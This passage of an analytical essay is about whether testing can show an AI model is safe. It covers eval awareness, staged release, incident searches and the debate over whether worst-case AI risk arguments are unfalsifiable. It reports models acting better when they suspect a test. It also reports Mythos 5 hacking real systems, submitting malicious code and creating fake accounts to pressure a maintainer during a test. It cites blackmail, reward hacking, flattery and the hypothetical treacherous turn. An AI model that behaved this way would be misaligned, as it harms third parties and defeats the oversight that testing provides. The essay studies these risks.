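The third row is probably too pessimistic, because a model may wonder about a test and then do what it would have done anyway. It could also be too optimistic, since the 400 remaining tests may be the easy or dull ones, in which there was little to misbehave about. Running more tests of the same sort helps in the middle rows but not in the last. A model that recognized every test and always behaved well in them would pass as reliably as a safe one, however many tests its developers ran. (The philosopher John Danaher has complained that on this reasoning no test could ever reassure anyone.)

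Some experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look better than they are. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when researchers increased it. Suppressing it requires access to the model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access too, because a deceptive model could otherwise seem harmless in their tests and behave differently after release. Developers can also make tests harder to recognize, for example by removing inconsistencies in the data and tool responses that reveal a test.

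Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connection on, as they usually did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

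Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that the targets were simulated may therefore have been partly an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. On this view, such suspicion weakens the evidence from a passed test much more than the evidence from a failed one.

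### Learning after launch

If models behave differently in tests, a company can watch them in real use. In a staged release, it first gives a model to a limited group and widens access if nothing goes wrong. In November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only to approved organizations in fields such as security and biomedical research. Everyone else could use Fable 5.2, the same model with extra safeguards, according to TrustList.

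Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a company that knew only a model's record of use would have to expand access slowly. After a million uses without a failure, the model would have a 91 percent chance of getting through the next 100,000 without one, but only a 10 percent chance of getting through the next nine million. Early users may also differ from later ones. A security firm's requests are a poor sample of what the public will ask, so a clean record with one group is weaker evidence about how the model will behave with the next.

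Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how much the incident rate depends on which transcripts are included. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorized access to real systems. It later found a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Three cases in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the wider search included so many transcripts from safer situations. In all four cases, someone had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

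Outside evaluators indirectly helped to find the fourth case. Anthropic's staff were gathering material for METR when they noticed some transcripts with internet access that their first search had missed. Outsiders may also think of tests that a company's own staff would not, but the value of their work depends on what they can see and publish. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 before release, but only for its ability to do AI research, not for alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

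Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the company's report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. They say Anthropic redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced an arrangement that gives outside evaluators more access to information than they had.

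All these ways of learning require that people can recover from the early failures, as they could from the incidents of 2026. AISI says the attack on the software project caused no real-world harm, and it has since improved the security and monitoring of its tests. Disconnecting the exercise from the internet would have prevented that attack, even if nobody had predicted the fake accounts. But a configuration error can reconnect a network, which is a reason to have several independent barriers.

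AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This applies the worst-case standard to the environment instead of the model. The aim is reasonable for today's models, and testers can check the barriers before they run anything dangerous. With a much more capable model, they would again face Yudkowsky's objection that no barrier is safe against a superintelligence. They would also need to meet the standard before the first test, since a model can do harm while a company is deciding whether to release it.

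## The charge that the argument cannot be falsified

If a model can recognize a test and behave well until the test ends, passing is weak evidence that the model is safe. Some critics think this makes the worst-case argument unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could count against it. Its supporters, they say, can treat bad behaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as pretence.

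### A deer in a forest fire

Danaher made an early version of the charge in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), comparing the fear of deceptive AI with an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. In a standard example, a deer dies in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Its suffering seems pointless, so they conclude that it probably is, and that God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reply that we can't infer that suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems so, because people understand very little about what is good and what it depends on. The deer's death may serve a purpose beyond human understanding.

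The AI counterpart is in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Critics of such warnings suggested keeping a new AI in a sealed simulation, testing it many times, and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom replied that an unfriendly AI might behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, and then take what he called a treacherous turn. Danaher pointed out that this reply also appeals to a mind far greater than ours to argue that we can't infer how things are from how they seem.

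Critics say sceptical theism should leave its believers unable to decide what to do. Someone who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree should obviously help, but a sceptical theist can't rule out that the child's suffering serves some greater good. Danaher thought Bostrom's view had a similar problem. Bostrom had suggested that an AI might fail tests on purpose to hide how capable it was. In that case a dangerous AI might already exist, and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, might be waiting for a chance to act.

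Danaher drew two opposite conclusions from this and did not choose between them. The first is that an idea must be absurd if it makes people suspect Watson. Such an idea resembles David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which is correct, though nobody lives by it. The second is that Bostrom wasn't worried enough, and that people should stop all AI research and hope they aren't too late.

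### The con man and the cookies

Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of Danaher's complaint with a story about a con man. A stranger promises to give a woman a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that a con man could use to steal ten billion from her. On Tuesday she tests the stranger by repeatedly asking for five-dollar bills. An honest benefactor and a con man would both hand them over, so the likelihood ratio (the probability of seeing this from a con man divided by the probability of seeing it from an honest person) is close to 1. By Bayes' rule, she should be about as suspicious after the test as she was before.

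Yudkowsky thought that a different kind of evidence could reassure her. For an AI, that might be a permanent record of its thoughts, which would capture the first intention to hide something before the AI could hide it. He also rejected the comparison with theism, because anyone can see why a con man would have a warm handshake, but nobody can explain how malaria serves a good God.

This is a good answer to the analogy, but the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only if the con man never slips. Suppose he has a 99 percent chance of keeping up the act in each test, independent of the others. His chance of passing 100 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, while an honest person always passes. If the woman started with even odds, she should now think there is a 27 percent chance that he is a con man. Today's AI models slip much more often, since they recognize many tests and still fail some.

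If a failed test would make her more suspicious, then to be consistent she must also become at least slightly less suspicious after a passed one. Otherwise she would know before the test that her suspicion could rise but not fall, and she should already have raised it.

Barnett and colleagues told a story with the opposite moral in reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that an AI's claim to be friendly is weak evidence of its motives when developers have trained it repeatedly until it says so. Barnett and colleagues answered that people could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but they argued that nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

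In both stories, the friendly act is about equally likely whatever the motive, so it gives observers no reason to change their opinion. If one cookie-baking colleague in a billion is a poisoner, the cookies don't change that figure. Nor do the five-dollar bills change the odds if nine in ten strangers who offer a billion dollars are con men. Neither story helps to settle the real disagreement, which is about how likely training is to produce a hostile system in the first place.

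### Predicting the end but not the middle

Matthew Barnett had made a related complaint in 2024, when MIRI announced that it would campaign for a halt to advanced AI development. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at less than 20 percent, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80 percent unless the world paused. He accepted that superintelligence was possible and could be dangerous, but argued that anyone who could justify such high confidence should also be able to predict something surprising that would happen before the disaster. He said MIRI's researchers rarely made such predictions.

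Yudkowsky answered that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Barnett called this a cop-out, and other people tried to settle the matter with examples. Scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 even though they can't forecast the weather two months ahead. But a forecast for 2100 nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, which people can check as those years arrive. Likewise, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will appear in the sky before the impact.

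A better example for Yudkowsky is a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, which is less than one in a billion billion. Physicists can be this confident about one atom because they have watched enormous numbers of others, but nobody has watched other civilizations build a superintelligence. Barnett made a similar reply to an example about chemical reactions, whose final state is often easier to predict than the steps in between. He said chemists have strong evidence that reactions settle down, but he had seen no comparable argument about AI.

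Barnett and colleagues went further in their 2025 essay, saying that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about superintelligent systems. They also said that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that today's AIs plot to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. These criticisms conflict, because if the theory predicts plots and nobody finds any, that is evidence against it, which makes the theory falsifiable.

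They may have meant that the theory's defenders won't accept such evidence, since they also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of claiming that every new result fits what the two had always believed. This criticism of how two people argue may be fair, but it doesn't show that the theory has no testable consequences.

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some recent evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users. Under a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one commenter denied that MIRI deserved any credit for predicting failures like these. Researchers had already seen reward hacking in 1998, when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot rewarded for staying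 on a track learned to shuttle back and forth along one straight section.

This counts against the idea that MIRI has special insight, because a prediction that everyone in a field already accepts can't show who understands the field best. But it also supports the claim that training finds loopholes.

### Whether both sides are equally untestable

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who mostly shares MIRI's worries, thinks critics misuse the word "unfalsifiable". In his view, calling a theory unfalsifiable only means that it makes the same predictions as some rival, so the rival is unfalsifiable too. For example, if a pessimist and an optimist both expect AI to become steadily more capable and useful, and disagree only about the final outcome, nothing observed before that outcome can support one view over the other.

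Kokotajlo also complained that the critics had changed their position. He said that they used to deny human-level AI was coming, but that when the evidence turned against them, they accepted it and began to call the rest of the pessimists' case untestable.

One critic replied that, on the usual definition, a statement can be falsifiable even if its negation isn't, and compared "Jesus will come again" with "Jesus will not come again". His arrival would contradict the second statement, but no observation could contradict the first, because he might still come later. Kokotajlo answered that each day without an arrival is slight evidence against the first statement, and that enough such days would come close to refuting it. He added that the usual definition would also rule out the main theories of cosmology, which give a tiny probability to almost any observation.

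How much each day without an arrival counts against the belief depends on when the believer expects one. Suppose the belief starts at even odds of being true and gives a 50 percent chance of an arrival within ten years. Ten years without one would lower its probability to one in three. If the believer says only that it will happen some day, ten years may change almost nothing. The same is true of AI forecasts. Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had published detailed predictions for the next several years.

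An untestable claim may still be true. If being untestable made a claim false, its opposite, which is often just as untestable, would also be false. A second commenter under the repost of Barnett and colleagues argued that some risks have to be worked out by logic, because the behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry about future systems, even if no current model could do it. Nick Hay used this kind of reasoning to discover that AIXI would seize its own reward signal. But such reasoning shows only that something could happen, which is not enough to justify a probability of 80 percent.

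### Three claims in one

In *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, Hickey complained that Bostrom's book lists so many ways to reach disaster that whenever someone rules one out, another replaces it. One reply was that an aeroplane can also fail in many ways, yet nobody calls safety engineering an unfalsifiable theory. After a long exchange, Hickey decided that most of the difficulty came from confusing what one can know with what one must do.

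That distinction helps here too, because the worst-case argument contains three claims that people have to judge in different ways:

1. An unknown loophole exists.
2. Capable systems will find it and use it.
3. Therefore designers should adopt the worst-case standard.

Someone can confirm that an unknown loophole exists by finding it, though it is then no longer unknown. They can refute the claim only if the possibilities are few enough to check one by one, as in tic-tac-toe, or if a proof covers them all. Failed searches do make a loophole less likely, but only to the extent that they would have found it. Suppose a tester gives even odds that a program has a flaw, and each round of testing has a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw if it is there. After 20 rounds without success, the tester should put the chance of a flaw at about 11 percent. If the flaw is beyond the tester's abilities,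 each round has no chance of finding it, and the odds should still be even. People fed random files to FFmpeg for years without knowing that they had almost no chance of finding a flaw it contained.

Claims about what an AI could do one day have the same form. In 2007, MIRI published a post about the power of intelligence which implied that an AI could earn money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis. A critic of MIRI later agreed that these predictions had aged well but called them unfalsifiable, because if one AI has no charisma, a later one still might. Observations could still confirm them, since a single AI that earned money would confirm the first.

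The claim that capable systems will find and use loopholes is testable once it specifies which systems, which loopholes and how soon. It has passed some hard tests. Mythos Preview found new flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and finding none would have counted against the claim. The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed, so it supports the claim much less than the software results do.

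The third claim is a decision rule. No experiment can show that it is true or false, so it should be judged by weighing the harm it prevents against the drawbacks of following it. It can be bad advice even if the other two claims are correct. A bank can be certain that its computers have unknown flaws and that thieves are looking for them, and still be better off staying open and insuring against the losses.

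### What a fall in cheating should do

Suppose researchers measure how often several generations of models cheat, using realistic tasks that the models can't recognize as tests. One hypothesis is that capable systems search for loopholes, and search better as they improve. The other is that cheating is a collection of bad habits that developers can train away. These likelihoods are invented:

| Trend in cheating | Probability if models search for loopholes | Probability if cheating is a set of habits |
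|---|---|---|
| Rises | 50% | 20% |
| No clear change | 30% | 30% |
| Falls | 20% | 50% |

A pessimist starts out 90 percent sure that models search for loopholes, or odds of 9 to 1. If cheating falls, the likelihood ratio is 20/50, or 0.4, so the pessimist's odds drop to 3.6 to 1, or 78 percent. An optimist who starts at 20 percent drops to 9 percent. If cheating rises, the ratio is 2.5, so the pessimist rises to 96 percent and the optimist to 38 percent. Three falls, if each were independent evidence, would bring the pessimist down to 37 percent.

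The pessimist may object that cheating would also seem to fall if models were getting better at hiding it. That is reasonable, but the probabilities in each column have to add up to 100 percent. If the pessimist raises the chance of an apparent fall from 20 to 45 percent and leaves "no clear change" at 30, only 25 percent remains for a rise. The table shows where each person ends up:

| Trend in cheating | Pessimist (starts at 90%) | Pessimist who expects hiding (starts at 90%) | Optimist (starts at 20%) |
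|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 96% | 92% | 38% |
| No clear change | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Falls | 78% | 89% | 9% |

A pessimist who expects AI systems to hide their cheating will hardly be reassured by a fall in cheating rates. But if they say in advance that these rates reveal little, they can't consistently treat a rise as strong evidence for their view. This answers the charge that any result can be claimed as support for the argument. The same standard applies to an optimist who attributes every rise to harder tests.

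The trends so far are mixed, so neither side should have changed its view much because of them. The example also leaves out harm, which could grow even if cheating became rarer.

### Unknown dangers on every side

An older objection to the third claim is that it proves too much. Unknown dangers could be a reason to reject any new technology, including vaccines and bridges. They could also be a reason not to delay one, since the next pandemic may be a disease that only advanced AI could cure in time. If designers had to rule out every unimagined harm before acting, they could neither build AI nor refuse to build it.

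Barnett's case against a pause relied mainly on its known downsides. He expected advanced AI to greatly reduce deaths and raise living standards, and pointed out that without it most people now alive will probably die before such benefits arrive. He also doubted that a pause would make AI much safer, because he expected the main dangers to come long after people had gradually handed over control.

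A calculation shows how much depends on such costs. Suppose AI could kill all eight billion people alive today, and that each year of delay costs ten million lives that AI-assisted medicine would have saved. The other numbers are also invented:

| Policy | Cut in the chance that everyone dies | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case standard, ten-year delay | 5 points | 400 million | 100 million | 300 million |
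| Margins, redundancy and testing, one-year delay | 4 points | 320 million | 10 million | 310 million |

Both policies are far better than doing nothing, but the weaker one has a slightly higher net benefit. If future generations also count, 80 billion lives are at stake instead of 8 billion, and the worst-case standard is clearly better, with a net benefit of 3.9 billion compared with 3.19 billion for the weaker policy. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whose lives count, which no observation of an AI will resolve.

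Some critics think the argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. In the discussion of *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, one commenter answered that people who worry about AI usually put the risk above 10 percent. A patient with a 50 percent chance of dying without an operation isn't making Pascal's wager by having the operation. This is a good reply, as long as the 10 percent comes from evidence and not just from how hard it is to rule something out. Danaher suspected that the debate often gives a scenario great weight merely because it is possible.

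### Search and irreversibility

To answer the objection, defenders of the worst-case standard must give a reason to treat AI differently from a vaccine or a bridge. They give two, both among the argument's premises.

The first is search, since a capable AI might look for the weak point of a safeguard. Most machines don't do this, but companies employ lawyers to find gaps in the law, and bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without any intelligence. People haven't made laws or antibiotics proof against every exploit. They revise the law and develop new drugs, though delays sometimes do serious harm. So search is a reason for designers to expect surprises, but they can often deal with them afterwards.

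The second reason is that they might not get the chance, which is Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try. His book with Soares sharply distinguishes an AI that people can still correct from one that would succeed if it tried to kill everyone.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend a long time in a similar position. If people engineered more intelligent humans over many generations, they would also see problems at each stage and could adjust. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about slow progress by comparing AI to dragons, which would roast their captors once fully grown, however slowly they had matured. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons are imaginary, while real language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because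 OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them.

That record is evidence that repeated correction works while people can still correct the system. Gradual progress makes the record more relevant, since each model differs less from the last. But even if capabilities grow smoothly, there may be a first system that people can't stop, and they might not know which one it is.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reaches a similar position. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares never clearly explain why they expect such a clean break. They may assume that machine intelligence will leap ahead at some threshold, as human intelligence did once our brains were several times larger than a chimpanzee's, but he considers this far from certain. Without a leap, each generation of AI could help make the next one safe. Yet he doesn't side with the optimists, because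 open questions don't prove that AI is safe. He also thinks people may have good reason to reject even a low risk of extinction.

Kraus also objects that the story at the centre of their book is implausible. Its AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis as soon as its training ends, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Events have so far supported him. In 2026 the leading companies tested their models at length, and OpenAI cancelled a release because of the results. The story was an illustration, not a forecast, so this is only modest evidence that people will respond to warnings.

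Far fewer technologies involve both search and irreversibility than carry unknown dangers. Besides AI, an engineered virus is one example, since nobody can recall it once it has spread, and evolution will favour variants that evade control. People treat such viruses with exceptional caution, but the laboratories that handle them rely on several layers of containment, not on a proof that nothing can escape. Search and irreversibility justify stricter rules for AI than for bridges, which answers the charge that the argument would forbid everything. They don't by themselves show that the rules have to meet the worst-case standard.

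### What would change each side's mind

Both sides have named some evidence that would matter to them. Yudkowsky would want to see inside an AI before it learned to hide its thoughts. In the discussion of *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, one defender of Bostrom's argument said that proving some method would safely align a superintelligence would refute one of the argument's premises. Barnett and colleagues ask for specific evidence that AIs are hiding malicious motives, and think the most plausible future risks are those that have already appeared in a milder form, such as flattery and reward hacking.

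These are demanding requests, since nobody may be able to supply such a proof, and evidence of hidden motives might come too late. It would be fair to ask both sides to respond to less conclusive results as well:

| Question | Should reassure pessimists | Should worry optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Do stronger models cheat more? | Cheating falls for several generations in tests that models can't recognize | Cheating rises although developers are trying to stop it |
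| Do safety methods carry over? | Methods developed on weak models keep working on much stronger ones | A method that worked for years suddenly fails on a more capable model |
| Can models hide their aims? | Investigators reliably find aims that other researchers have planted in models | A model passes every test, and investigators later discover a hidden aim |
| Do loopholes run out? | New models stop finding serious flaws in software that older models have searched | Every new model finds more of them |

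People can also show how much they believe a claim by betting on it. A pessimist who wins an ordinary bet on human extinction can't collect, so the optimist has to pay first and get the money back later. Two commenters discussed such a bet under the repost of Barnett and colleagues. The optimist expected to earn 7.5 percent a year by investing the money in shares instead, which over nine years would turn $1,000 into $1,920. He guessed he had a 75 percent chance of being repaid, so he would need to be owed at least $2,560. For an honest borrower who discounts the future at the same rate, the loan is worth taking only if there is more than a 25 percent chance that by then everyone will be dead or money will no longer matter. The two liked the idea but put off settling the terms.
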